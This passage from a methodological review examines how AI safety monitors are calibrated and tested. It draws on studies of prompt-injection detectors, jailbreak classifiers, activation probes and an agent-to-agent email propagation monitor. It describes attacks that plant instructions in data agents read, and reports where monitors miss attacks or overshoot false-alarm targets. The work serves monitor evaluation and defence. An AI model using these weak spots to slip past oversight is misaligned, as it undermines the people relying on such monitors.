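Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, give a further reason not to rely on the old experience, which came mostly from leaderboards with a single score. Many benchmarks now report a score for each of several tasks. A new model can then be the best under some weighting of the tasks even if it isn't the best overall, so many more submissions produce informative feedback. If the number of tasks is fixed, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of tasks is comparable to that logarithm, the test set must grow with the square root of the number of submissions, which is as bad as in general adaptive testing.

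Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. The attacker submitted thousands of random rules for choosing between two models and combined the ones that received favourable feedback. When the attacker received feedback on all tasks, the winner lost first place on held-out data in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when the attacker learned only about new records in the overall score. They leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary development. It could plausibly affect monitors, since their developers usually want a separate detection rate for each kind of attack and a false-alarm rate for each kind of harmless traffic.

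### Freezing the monitor and testing it once

The simplest way to keep the no-double-use rule is for the developer to freeze everything that can affect an alarm before she opens the held-out part. This includes the version of the underlying model, the layer, the weights, the judge's prompt, the method of combining scores over a long transcript, and the threshold. She also writes down what counts as one case, which kinds of attack are in scope, and what result she would regard as a failure. Otherwise she could still explain away the misses afterwards, as Velikovsky did.

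She then records all this where she cannot quietly edit it. One method is to send a colleague outside the project a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. She runs the test once and publishes the result, good or bad. The run counts once she has seen any scores. If the program crashes before producing any, she can run it again, but she should mention the crash.

The record has to include failed runs, because readers can only allow for selection if they know how many monitors were tried. A score of 85% is weaker evidence when it comes from the best of twenty monitors than when it comes from the only one tested, even if the two monitors are identical.

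Any later change counts as new fitting. The developer in the running example may raise the threshold after seeing nine false alarms, but the 500 harmless held-out transcripts then become calibration data, and their false-alarm rate at the new threshold is no longer a test. The detection rate on the harmful transcripts is still a fair test if the harmless results alone prompted the change, but if she also looked at which attacks the monitor had missed, she needs new attacks.

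This means the protocol needs a lot of data. A developer who expects to need four rounds could divide her 1,000 harmful transcripts into four batches of 250, but the margin of error around an 84% detection rate would rise from 2.3 to 4.5 points. A compromise that needs less data is the one-bit version of the Ladder that Bertran's team used, in which the developer learns only whether a new version beat the best so far. With 5,000 test cases, up to 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, they could guarantee the first result to within 2.4 points and the seventh to within 4.7, with 95% confidence overall. With 1,000 cases, the same formula gives 5.3 and 10.5 points.

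None of this helps against near-duplicates or contamination, which are already there when the developer freezes the monitor. She has to search the benchmark for close matches before she splits it. For contamination, the safest test cases are those written after the underlying model's training cutoff.

### What developers disclose

In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) describe PromptGuard 2, Meta's small open-source text classifier for jailbreaks. They say they tested it on a private benchmark that they built from different datasets than the training data. The larger version caught 97.5% of the English attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while its predecessor caught 21.2%.

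It is less clear whether they set the threshold without using the test data. They define the 97.5% as the share of attacks caught when the classifier flags 1% of benign prompts, which suggests that they set the threshold on the test's own benign prompts. If so, they applied rule A to the test data. Only the 97.5% is then a finding, because they chose the 1%, and a threshold fixed beforehand might have flagged more than 1% of the benign prompts.

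For a second comparison, they used AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. They set each detector's threshold so that false alarms reduced the agent's success on ordinary tasks by 3%, and then compared how many attacks still succeeded. They don't mention setting aside any tasks for calibration. The comparison between detectors is probably fair because they were all treated alike, but the 3% again doesn't measure how much success the agent would lose on new tasks.

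Chennabasappa and colleagues also tried several Llama models as the judge in a monitor called AlignmentCheck and singled out Llama 4 Maverick, which caught over 83% of attacks on an internal benchmark with 2.5% false alarms. They chose it on the same tests that they report, so luck in those tests may have inflated its score. The effect is probably small. Even if six judges were equally good and made independent errors on 300 attacks, luck would raise the best one's score by less than three points. The smallest models also had so many more false alarms that luck cannot explain the difference.

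Kramár and colleagues are more explicit about Google's Gemini monitors, stating both where the threshold came from and how the test data differed.

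## Whether a random split of a one-developer benchmark is a real test

Suppose the developer in the running example did not use her held-out part until she had finished the monitor. The test seems fair because the harmless transcripts were split at random between the held-out part and the calibration slice. But it also seems easy, because she wrote and labelled both parts herself, from the same 40 templates.

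### What shuffling guarantees

The argument for an arbitrary split, a random one that ignores template, source and author, rests on symmetry. The developer could have set the threshold on any 500 of her 1,000 harmless transcripts and tested it on the rest. If the transcripts are exchangeable, every choice had the same chance, before the shuffle, of producing any given test result. This agrees with the reading of Worrall in which fitting uses up an amount of evidence rather than particular data.

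Shuffling the transcripts before splitting them makes the two halves comparable, regardless of how the developer wrote them. If no scores tie, a threshold at the fifth-highest score in one half will flag about five transcripts in the other half on average. But for the threshold to behave the same way on a new transcript, that transcript must be exchangeable with the old ones. The shuffle can't ensure this, because the new transcript wasn't among those shuffled.

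In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested 23 language-model judges on 132 short texts from AgentDojo, 35 of which state an attacker's goal. Ray set the thresholds using these attack texts, to limit misses rather than false alarms. Ray repeated the random split into halves 500 times and acknowledges that this measures "finite-sample behavior, not deployment exchangeability". With a 5% limit on misses, every judge blocked everything, because the method needs at least 19 attacks for that limit and each half has only 17 or 18. Repeating the split revealed this shortage but could not show whether real attacks resemble the 35 in the test.

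If the benchmark is a random sample from some population, and the held-out part has not influenced the monitor, then the monitor's error rates on a random held-out part are unbiased estimates of its error rates in that population. Such a test is useful because it would expose a probe that had merely memorised its training transcripts.

A random split leaves open which population the benchmark samples. In the running example, that population is the transcripts these 40 templates can produce, and no company will ever deploy the monitor on them.

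### What one developer puts on both sides

The transcripts in a single-developer benchmark share more than templates. If the developer used a language model to fill in the templates, the model's typical phrasing appears in every transcript. Her labelling rules decide the borderline cases, so if she labels all questions about picking locks harmless, they are labelled harmless in both halves. The attacks also reflect her idea of harm, so both halves lack any kind of attack she didn't think of.

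A random split cannot reveal that a monitor relies on any of this. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. They examined benchmarks that pair each request with a picture, and fitted a simple classifier using only colour statistics from a coarse grid laid over each picture. On cases outside its training data, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.989 on VLGuard and 1.000 on MMSafeAware. The safe and unsafe pictures evidently came from visibly different collections, so a monitor could pass a held-out test on either benchmark without using any information about danger.

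Wording can also reveal whether a request is harmful. Zhang and colleagues paired harmless and harmful requests from the MOSSBench benchmark with the same photographs, so that the photograph could not be used to tell them apart. A probe given a blank grey picture instead still reached an AUROC of 0.96. Removing every pair that contained a word from a list of 80 hazard terms made no real difference, because the harmful requests also differed from the harmless ones in phrasing.

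Zhang and colleagues' most useful result for calibration concerns MSSBench, where each photograph appears with several requests. They trained a probe on one part of the benchmark, set its threshold for 5% false alarms on a second part, and tested it on a third. They did this once keeping all copies of each request on the same side of the split, and once doing the same for photographs.

| Kept on the same side | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
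|---|---|---|
| Requests | 2.6% | 88.0% |
| Photographs | 2.2% | 29.9% |

When the split kept only the requests together, 58.5% of the cases shared a photograph with the training data. Each photograph in MSSBench keeps the same label wherever it appears, so the probe could do well by recognising photographs. The false-alarm rate did not reveal this, so a developer who checked only whether her threshold had met its target would have missed it. On VSCBench, where only 2% of cases shared a photograph, the same probe's detection rate differed much less between the two splits, at 51.6% and 41.3%.

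### Unseen cases as accommodation

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, make a more general argument against such tests. They start from the philosopher Roger White's definitions, under which a theory accommodates a fact if somebody built the theory to entail it, and predicts the fact if the theory entails it without having been built to. They apply this to a trained network by asking whether training selected the network to give a particular correct output for a particular input.

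A network was trained to recognise breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, using small image patches from eight slides made at one Dutch hospital. Its average AUROC was 0.98 on two further slides from that hospital and 0.94 on 34,904 patches from a second hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently.

Pizzochero and Ratti argue that a correct answer on a new patch can be wholly or partly an accommodation, though most people would call it a prediction. They use Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, a regularity that allows a shorter description of some data than listing every data point. In their view, training selects a network for the patterns it captures, not for its answers to individual images. An unseen patch from the first hospital has the same patterns as the training patches, including the hospital's way of staining. In the idealised case where nothing else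 differs, they call a correct answer to it a "pure accommodation". A patch from the second hospital shares the patterns that mark cancer but has its own staining, so a correct answer there is part accommodation and part prediction.

To measure the mixture, they propose a prediction score. The network represents each patch as 512 non-negative numbers, rescaled so that the list has length one as a vector. If D is the average distance from a new patch to its k nearest training patches, the score is

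S = D / √2

Two such lists can be at most √2 apart, so S ranges from 0, for a patch that matches its nearest training patches exactly, to 1, for a patch that has nothing in common with them. With k = 10, the median S at the second hospital was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for wrong ones. The network was also less confident about patches with higher S. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that machine-learning models mostly succeed by accommodation and tend to fail where success would be most impressive.

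The result was similar for ESM-2, a large protein model, on 300 proteins that entered a database five years after its training data ended. The median score for its correct answers was between 0.16 and 0.22, depending on k.

### Whether the argument proves too much

If a successful prediction counts as accommodation whenever it reuses familiar patterns, Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight might count too, since it depends on facts about gravity that were already present in older data. Pizzochero and Ratti reply to this objection that Einstein's theory was also constrained by principles, such as the equivalence principle, that did not come from the data. A network has only a generic architecture and no comparable principles.

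That may resolve the difficulty in Einstein's case, but the cancer network raises another. A large enough network can memorise the answers to its training cases even if they were assigned at random, and it will then do no better than chance on new ones. The cancer network could easily have failed in this way on the two held-out slides but did not, so by Mayo's standard, or Schurz's, its success is evidence for something. If "accommodation" meant "no support", the argument would wrongly deny this.

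Pizzochero and Ratti reject the view that only predictions can strongly confirm a model. They hold that we gain reason to trust a network when it stays correct as the distribution of its inputs changes. Their best point is that a network relying on the first hospital's staining would have done just as well on that hospital's held-out slides as one that recognises cancer. Success on those slides therefore gives a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two explanations. This argument is convincing, and it does not depend on calling anything an accommodation.

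The prediction score seems less helpful. As k increased from 1 to 1,000, the median score rose from 0.10 to 0.18 for held-out patches from the first hospital and from 0.10 to 0.19 for patches from the second. The score therefore hardly distinguishes the two tests, although Pizzochero and Ratti think only the second is evidence against reliance on staining. One possible reason is that the score measures distance in the network's representation. A network that had learned to ignore staining would place the two hospitals' patches close together, so its success at the second hospital would get a low score.

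Both hospitals' patches come from one collection, CAMELYON17-WILDS, with one labelling rule, so testing on the second hospital is not quite equivalent to testing on a second developer's benchmark. AUROC also doesn't depend on a threshold, so its fall from 0.98 to 0.94 doesn't show how the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold would have changed.

### From a trained network to one threshold

The cancer network has millions of adjustable weights, while the developer in the running example fitted a single number, her threshold. She chose it so that about 1% of harmless transcripts from these templates would raise an alarm. The absence of alarms on 491 held-out harmless transcripts is therefore an accommodation in Pizzochero and Ratti's terms, which is consistent with the earlier finding that random scores would pass the same test.

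Their argument doesn't apply to the 840 detections, because nobody selected anything to make the monitor flag these transcripts. If the developer had trained the weights on other transcripts from the same templates, the argument would apply in full, because the training would have selected the monitor for those templates' patterns.

The detections could mislead even if nobody had fitted the monitor to the benchmark, because a score that responds only to a telltale phrase in this developer's attacks would still catch them. The weakness of a random split is therefore a separate problem from using the same data for calibration and testing.

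### What 500 related transcripts are worth

The templates also affect how precise the results are. Transcripts from one template tend to get similar scores, so the twenty-fifth adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians have a correction for this, the design effect, which goes back to Leslie Kish in 1965. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to classifiers. If each template supplies m cases, the variance of the result is larger than for independent cases by a factor of

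Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the within-template correlation, the share of total variance that comes from differences between templates. It is 0 if the template makes no difference, and 1 if all cases from one template have the same outcome. The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect.

The held-out part has 25 transcripts from each of the 20 harmless templates. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8, so the 500 transcripts carry as much information as 500/5.8, or about 86, independent ones. The 1,000 harmful transcripts, with 50 from each template, carry as much information as about 93 independent ones.

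| Within-template correlation | Worth of 500 harmless transcripts | Worth of 1,000 harmful transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.04 | 255 | 338 |
| 0.2 | 86 | 93 |
| 0.74 | 27 | 27 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |

Transcripts generated from 20 templates are never equivalent to more than 20/ρ independent cases, or 100 if ρ is 0.2, no matter how many the developer generates. Generating more transcripts from the same templates is easy, but it soon adds almost no information.

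Measured correlations differ widely between benchmarks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a correlation of about 0.74 within a template for GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in fixed templates. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 51% of the time. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the correlation within a code repository was only about 0.04.

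Correlations on other benchmarks are more extreme in both directions. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), whose questions about industrial maintenance come from a set of rules, reports correlations of around 0.9 within a rule, which widen a margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of language models on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark, and found a typical correlation within a subject of only 0.001. That still nearly doubled the variance, because each subject had about 859 questions. These figures come from language models answering questions, not monitors raising alarms, so the 0.2 in the running example is only a guess. The developer could estimate the true value from her own results.

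Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same correction to safety prompts written from templates, but warns against putting the effective sample size into an exact binomial interval, which requires a whole number of independent cases. A beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own alarm rate, is better. If the threshold's true false-alarm rate averages 1% across templates and ρ is 0.2, the probability of nine or more alarms among the 500 held-out transcripts is about 21%, compared with 6.7% for independent transcripts. The probability of no alarms rises from 0.7% to 19%, so a result with no alarms would also be much weaker evidence of a low false-alarm rate than it appears.

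The detection rate of 84% has a margin of error of about 7.5 points instead of 2.3. This barely weakens the claim that the score does better than chance on these templates. In the worst case, each template counts as a single case. If 17 of the 20 harmful templates then scored above all 20 harmless ones, the result would still be very unlikely to be luck, because a random ranking of the 40 templates would put harmful ones in all of the top 17 places only about once in 78 million times.

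The false-alarm limit worsens far more. With one transcript from each of the 20 harmless templates, the lowest limit the developer can certify with 95% confidence is 13.9%, far above her 1% target.

### A sample of one developer

These corrections deal with differences between one developer's templates. Another developer's templates may differ from hers in ways that her own templates do not differ from each other. If the 500 held-out transcripts serve as an estimate of the false-alarm rate across developers in general, the variance of that estimate has three parts:

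Variance = σ_D² + σ_T²/20 + σ_W²/500

Here σ_D² is the variance between developers, σ_T² the variance between one developer's templates, and σ_W² the variance between transcripts from one template. More transcripts shrink the σ_W² term and more templates shrink the σ_T² term, but only more developers can shrink the σ_D² term, because it is divided by the number of developers, which is one in this benchmark.

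Her benchmark can't be used to estimate σ_D², because the usual estimate of a variance divides by the sample size minus one, which is zero for one developer. Qiu had the same problem with 40 programming tasks from a single repository. A common way to build a confidence interval is to resample whole repositories, but with only one repository every resample is identical, and none of the resulting intervals contained the true score.

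Qiu estimates the missing variance from earlier results. Using the records of ten other systems on the same tasks, Qiu widened the intervals so that about 95% of them contained the true score, even with one repository. Something similar might work for monitors if somebody tested several of them on benchmarks from many developers and published the spread. A new developer could then attach a realistic margin of error to a result from her own benchmark, provided that her monitor behaved roughly like the others. Qiu found that the correlation varied considerably between systems, so this margin would suit a typical monitor better than an unusual one.

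### Splitting by template

A developer who has only her own benchmark can make the test harder with a grouped split, which keeps all transcripts from one template on the same side of the split. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) uses a grouped split to train and test classifiers that judge 16 language models' answers to the same adversarial questions. It keeps all answers to one question together, since a classifier could otherwise learn to recognise the question. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) splits its conversations by the type of trap they contain, with 108 types for calibration and 252 for the test.

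In the running example, the developer could set the threshold on ten harmless templates and test it on the other ten. The number of templates then matters far more than the number of transcripts. If she draws one transcript from each calibration template and sets the threshold at the highest score, a transcript from a new template has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher. For an average false-alarm rate of 1%, she would need at least 99 calibration templates. This shortage was hard to see with the random split because her 500 transcripts looked independent.

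Grouping helps only if the developer groups by the right thing. Zhang and colleagues' probe detected 88.0% of the harmful cases under a grouped split, but the split grouped cases by request when it should have grouped them by photograph. Qiu made a similar mistake at first, dividing GSM-Symbolic's templates into a small part and a large part separately within each of three difficulty levels. Most of the original questions behind the small part's templates were also behind templates in the large part, at another level.

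Sometimes a split can't separate everything that cases share. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026), a study of software that converts databases, uses 1,833 examples, many of which share a conversion target or a family of documentation with others. Grouping by both would put 96% of the examples into a single block that can't be split, so the study grouped by target alone, even though documentation would still be shared across the split.

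A grouped split need not change the result much. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) tested programs that sort purchases into categories. Letting identical items appear on both sides of the split overstated the accuracy of the word-based programs by 0.8 to 8.6 points. Grouping removed this overlap but left near-duplicates and shared brand names. Similarly, if one developer wrote all the templates, keeping each template on one side of the split still leaves both sides with the same generator, labelling rules and idea of harm.

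### From a benchmark score to a wider claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka offer a way to organise these problems. They adapt validity theory, which psychologists developed to decide what follows from the score on an intelligence test, and treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument. A score by itself supports very little. It becomes evidence for a wider claim through a series of inferences, each with its own conditions. Four of these inferences matter for a monitor:

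- *Generalization* leads from the score to the error rate on new cases of the same kind, and depends on the conditions about independence and sample size that they list.
- *Extrapolation* leads from there to other benchmarks. The rates must hold up when the source of the cases changes.
- *Conceptualization* leads to the task itself, here detecting harm. The cases must cover the relevant kinds of harm, the labels must describe them properly, and the error rates must reflect what counts as doing the task well.
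- *Decision* leads to using the monitor in a service. The threshold must reflect the real costs of errors, treat groups of users fairly and have no bad effects on the wider system.

The educational researcher Michael Kane compares the inferences drawn from a test score to the spans of a bridge, where one weak span can bring down the whole. A random split tests only generalization, the inference to other items like those in the benchmark. This span was already the strongest, so a developer who doubles her held-out part would do better to spend the extra effort on extrapolation, the inference to cases outside the benchmark.

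Extrapolation may also succeed for one purpose and fail for another. Freiesleben and Zezulka find that the ranking of models on ImageNet usually carries over to other image collections, while their scores often fall sharply. They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better, but not about absolute error rates. If monitors behave similarly, a one-developer benchmark could be a reasonable guide to which of two monitors to buy, but not to how many false alarms either will raise. A threshold set on that benchmark would also be likely to transfer badly, because it depends on absolute scores.

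Kaur proves a strong version of this point for tests of language models. Passing any number of test prompts without harm puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in use unless something links the test prompts to the prompts users send. All the harm could come from prompts that users send constantly but the test almost never includes. Kaur also measured how similar the prompts in two well-known attack benchmarks are to 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to each other and 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. The lower score is unsurprising because most users aren't attacking anything, and Kaur notes that the benchmarks could still be close to real attacks. Kaur did not compare real queries with the benchmark's *harmless* cases, which is the comparison that matters for a monitor's false-alarm rate.

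### The claim each test supports

The possible tests change different things between the calibration slice and the test cases, so a good result can rule out different explanations depending on the test.

| Test cases | What changes | Claim that a good result supports | Explanation still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary split | Details within a template | The rates hold for more transcripts from these templates | The score depends on features of these templates |
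| Grouped split by template | The scenario as well | The rates hold for new templates by this developer | The score depends on her generator or labelling rules |
| Second developer's benchmark | Usually also the generator, the labelling rules and the picture of harm | The monitor works beyond one developer's cases | The two developers share habits or sources |
| Real traffic | Everything that differs between benchmarks and use | The false-alarm rate holds in this service at present | The monitor misses attacks that nobody has noticed |

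Each step down the table, up to the second developer's benchmark, adds to the claim about detection. But the second benchmark is useful only to the extent that its developer worked independently of the first. If both developers generate their transcripts with the same language model, or copy attacks from the same public list, their benchmarks are closer to two templates than to two sources. Two developers are also too few to estimate reliably how much developers differ.

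Real traffic is best for measuring the false-alarm rate, and it needs few labels. Suppose a monitor flags 180 of 10,000 real requests, and the operator has good reason to think that at most ten of the 10,000 are attacks. If so, at least 170 of the alarms are false, and the false-alarm rate is between 1.7% and 1.8%, which the operator can work out without anyone reading the requests. The operator still has to allow for users who send many similar requests, just as the developer has to allow for templates.

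The same traffic is almost useless for estimating the detection rate. The monitor may have caught all ten attacks or none, and a reviewer who reads only the flagged requests won't see any attacks it missed.

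## What happened when calibrated monitors met data from another source

A threshold set on one benchmark is useful only if it keeps roughly its intended false-alarm rate on the cases the monitor later checks. Tehabsim and colleagues call this calibration transfer. Several researchers measured it in 2026 by setting a threshold on one collection of cases and counting the false alarms on another. In some studies, the second collection used new templates by the same person or new tasks from the same benchmark, while in others it came from different teams or members of the public.

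A threshold can be too low for the new cases, which increases false alarms, or too high, which makes the monitor miss attacks it could have caught. In the second case the false-alarm rate looks excellent, so a study has to report both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate.

### New templates and formats

Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested DonkeyRail, a public monitor for instructions that spread from one AI agent to the next by email. DonkeyRail uses three measures of overlapping wording to compare an agent's reply with the emails the agent has retrieved, and raises an alarm if they are too similar. Harmless replies can also resemble earlier emails, for example when a user asks the agent to quote one.

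Xiao wrote 24 request templates for calibration and 24 others for the test, and combined each with eight emails. The test emails also had a different format. Two language models, gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol, each produced 192 harmless calibration replies and 192 harmless test replies. The threshold was just above the fourth-highest calibration score, so at most three of the 192 calibration replies could trigger an alarm.

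| Model writing the replies | Calibration alarms | Test alarms | False-alarm rate on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 0 of 192 | 15 of 192 | 7.8% |
| Sol | 0 of 192 | 69 of 192 | 35.9% |

The monitor raised no alarms on the calibration data, which implies that the four highest scores were tied. At this threshold, it caught only one of the 19 Luna replies that passed a working instruction on to two further agents. At its default threshold of 0.5, it caught 11 of them but also raised 70 false alarms on the test replies. Sol produced no such replies, so the monitor's detection rate for Sol is undefined.

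The 192 replies are not independent, because each template supplied eight. Luna's 15 false alarms could have come from as few as two templates. If all 48 templates were exchangeable, the two with the highest scores would both land in the test half about 24% of the time, so bad luck could explain Luna's result. Bad luck is a poor explanation for Sol's 69 alarms, which must have come from at least nine templates. The nine highest-scoring templates would all land in the test half less than 0.1% of the time.

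In an earlier experiment, Xiao used the same three request templates for calibration and testing. The calibrated threshold was 0.99998 on a scale from 0 to 1, and almost no replies scored that high. It gave no false alarms among the 192 test replies, which looked like perfect transfer, but it also caught none of the 13 replies that passed on a working instruction.

The two experiments had different mixtures of requests, and in the later one the request wording and the email format changed together, so it is unclear which change mattered. Half of the later requests asked for a quotation or a reused template, which is probably a larger share than in ordinary email. But Xiao wrote the requests for both halves of that experiment, so a threshold can fail even when the developer stays the same.

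### New tasks in the same benchmark

Gao tested a monitor's thresholds on AgentDojo. Just after the agent reads data containing an attacker's instruction, the monitor uses the agent's activations to estimate whether the agent will follow that instruction. Gao used different user tasks for training, calibration and testing, but kept the agent, the benchmark and the type of attack the same.

With 100 harmless calibration cases and a 10% limit on false alarms, the order-statistic bound allowed a threshold at the fifth-highest score, which certified a false-alarm rate of at most 8.9% with 95% confidence. On the test, the monitor flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%). A version that used text instead of activations flagged 15 (20.0%), as did a version that combined the two. Gao calculates that the probability of 14 or more alarms would be 0.17% if all the cases were independent draws from one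 distribution.

That probability is likely too low, because cases from the same task may be correlated. Gao's training, calibration and test sets contain 583 cases, and AgentDojo has only 97 user tasks, so each task supplies at least six cases on average. The 100 calibration cases may come from about 20 tasks. If the correlation within a task is 0.2, roughly adjusting for it raises the probability to about 2%. This still suggests that the test tasks differed from the calibration tasks, but much less strongly.

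The result also depends on what counts as one case. Gao ran the agent ten times on each case and counted a false alarm if any harmless attempt triggered one. Afterwards, Gao recalculated the results with fewer attempts, setting a new threshold each time:

| Attempts per case | Harmless test cases | False alarms, text monitor | False alarms, combined monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 8.8% | 11.8% |
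| 3 | 55 | 12.7% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 66 | 12.1% | 10.6% |
| 10 | 75 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

With five attempts or fewer, the rates are close to the 10% target. Gao chose ten attempts before the test and warns against replacing the main result with one of the others, but judging by the table, the large overshoot seems partly due to using ten attempts.

A monitor can also stay within its false-alarm limit on average but exceed it in one part of the benchmark. At the stricter 5% limit, the text monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall, but 14.3% of those set in the messaging application Slack, where both false alarms occurred.

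Thresholds did transfer in two of Gao's other tests. For a monitor of high-stakes requests, a threshold certified at a 10% limit produced 2.0% false alarms. The monitor that predicts refusals also stayed within its limit, although 207 of its 969 test requests had appeared in the official training set, and 52 of those were also in the calibration data. On the 762 new requests, it caught 76.6% of refusals with 6.4% false alarms, compared with 77.8% and 8.7% on the full test, so the overlap does not explain why it stayed within its limit. With 23 harmless calibration units, the web-browsing monitor did not get a threshold that Gao could test for transfer.

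### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In leave-one-dataset-out testing, a researcher collects benchmarks from many teams, trains a monitor on all but one benchmark, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every benchmark. Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the cases together, so the monitor has always trained on other cases from the same teams as its test cases.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared ordinary cross-validation with leave-one-dataset-out testing on 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two closely related datasets and fitted linear probes to the activations of four language models. AUROCs were 0.080 to 0.165 lower with leave-one-dataset-out testing than with ordinary cross-validation. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912.

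Fomin tested the Llama probe on emails from the energy company Enron, all labelled harmless, so every flag was a false alarm. After training on other Enron emails, the probe flagged 0.8% of a held-out Enron test set. When Fomin left Enron out of the training data, it flagged 17.4% of Enron emails. The threshold was fixed at 0.5, not calibrated for a target rate. Still, a developer who had tested only on held-out Enron emails would have expected about one-twentieth of the false alarms that the probe raised without Enron in its training data.

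One reason for the gap is that 11 of the 17 datasets are either entirely harmful or entirely harmless. A probe can classify their prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they come from, and a separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations with 89% accuracy. This is not the whole explanation, because ordinary cross-validation still overstated accuracy by 12.5 points for five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, and none changed average accuracy on left-out datasets by more than two points.

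The fall in AUROC may exaggerate how much ranking ability the probes lost. Fomin pooled the scores for all the left-out datasets, but a slightly different probe scored each one. If one probe gives everything higher scores than another does, the pooled AUROC can fall even though each probe still ranks the prompts in its own dataset well. AUROC can't be computed on a dataset with only harmful prompts, so for most of the left-out datasets it is hard to tell whether the probe ranks prompts worse or its scores are shifted relative to the other probes' scores.

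Results for individual datasets are hard to predict. When InjecAgent, a set of attacks on agents that use tools, was left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks, while the probe on the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none.

### A 1% threshold on three new sources

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested released detectors of prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that a language model will read. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of 399 harmless prompts from one public dataset, then applied it unchanged to harmless text from three others. The first three detectors are small classifiers, and the last is a general language model acting as judge.

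| Detector | 778 emails and tables | 398 ordinary prompts | 339 harmless prompts with words typical of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 39.7% | 1.3% | 46.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 14.5% | 16.6% | 19.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 2.7% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.1% | 8.8% | 2.9% |

With 399 calibration prompts, sampling error alone would put the true false-alarm rate above about 2.3% only one time in 20, so it cannot explain most of the results in this table. The last column is a deliberately hard test, but the other two contain ordinary material.

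The ranking of the detectors changes too. ProtectAI-v2 has the fewest false alarms on ordinary prompts and the most on the other two sources. Someone comparing detectors by their false alarms on one source could therefore choose the wrong one, even if they needed only the ranking and not the exact rates.

The larger Prompt-Guard-2 classifier caught 97.5% of English attacks on Meta's private benchmark at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught 47% of attacks on the dataset that Biswas used for calibration. The detection rate evidently depends heavily on the benchmark, though the two datasets may define an attack differently, and it is unclear which is closer to real attacks.

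### Vision-language probes on each other's benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues set thresholds on one benchmark and applied them to another, using VSCBench and MSSBench, which both pair requests with pictures. They tested two vision-language models, with probes at four layers of each, and aimed for a 5% false-alarm rate. When the calibration and test data came from the same benchmark but shared no photographs, the actual false-alarm rates ranged from 2.2% to 6.7%.

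The false-alarm rate depended on which benchmark was used to set the thresholds. Thresholds set on VSCBench gave 1.7% to 13.6% false alarms on MSSBench, while thresholds set on MSSBench gave 55.0% to 79.5% on VSCBench. A researcher who tested only one direction might have judged transfer to be either mediocre or hopeless, depending on which direction they chose.

The asymmetry could arise because harmless cases score higher on one benchmark than on the other. A threshold set on the lower-scoring benchmark would then produce too many false alarms on the higher-scoring one, and a threshold moved the other way would produce too few. But in this study some false-alarm rates in the better direction were also above 5%, so the benchmarks probably differ in more than their average scores.

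### From written instructions to user traffic

Tehabsim and colleagues ran the test closest to real use. They set thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, aiming for a 5% false alarm rate. They then counted false alarms on harmless prompts that real people had sent to chatbots, 500 from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat.

For MTK, their detector that relies on banks of example prompts, the false-alarm rate on ToxicChat depended on the language model that supplied the activations:

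| Language model | MTK's false-alarm rate on ToxicChat (target 5%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% |
| Mistral | 27.2% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% |

On Llama-2, the rate was also high on WildChat, at 20.0%, and a simpler linear probe had a rate of 19.8% on ToxicChat. Chance variation in the small calibration set probably doesn't explain any of these figures, because calibrating on 200 prompts would give a true rate above about 8% only one time in 20.

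The choice of Dolly may have made the problem worse. MTK's bank of 800 harmless examples contains 300 from Dolly, and the linear probe was trained on the same bank. The team removed exact overlaps from the calibration set, but the remaining Dolly prompts came from a source that the detectors had learned to treat as harmless. Those prompts probably scored unusually low, which would have lowered the threshold. Calibrating on a source also used for training may have this effect even if no prompt appears in both sets.

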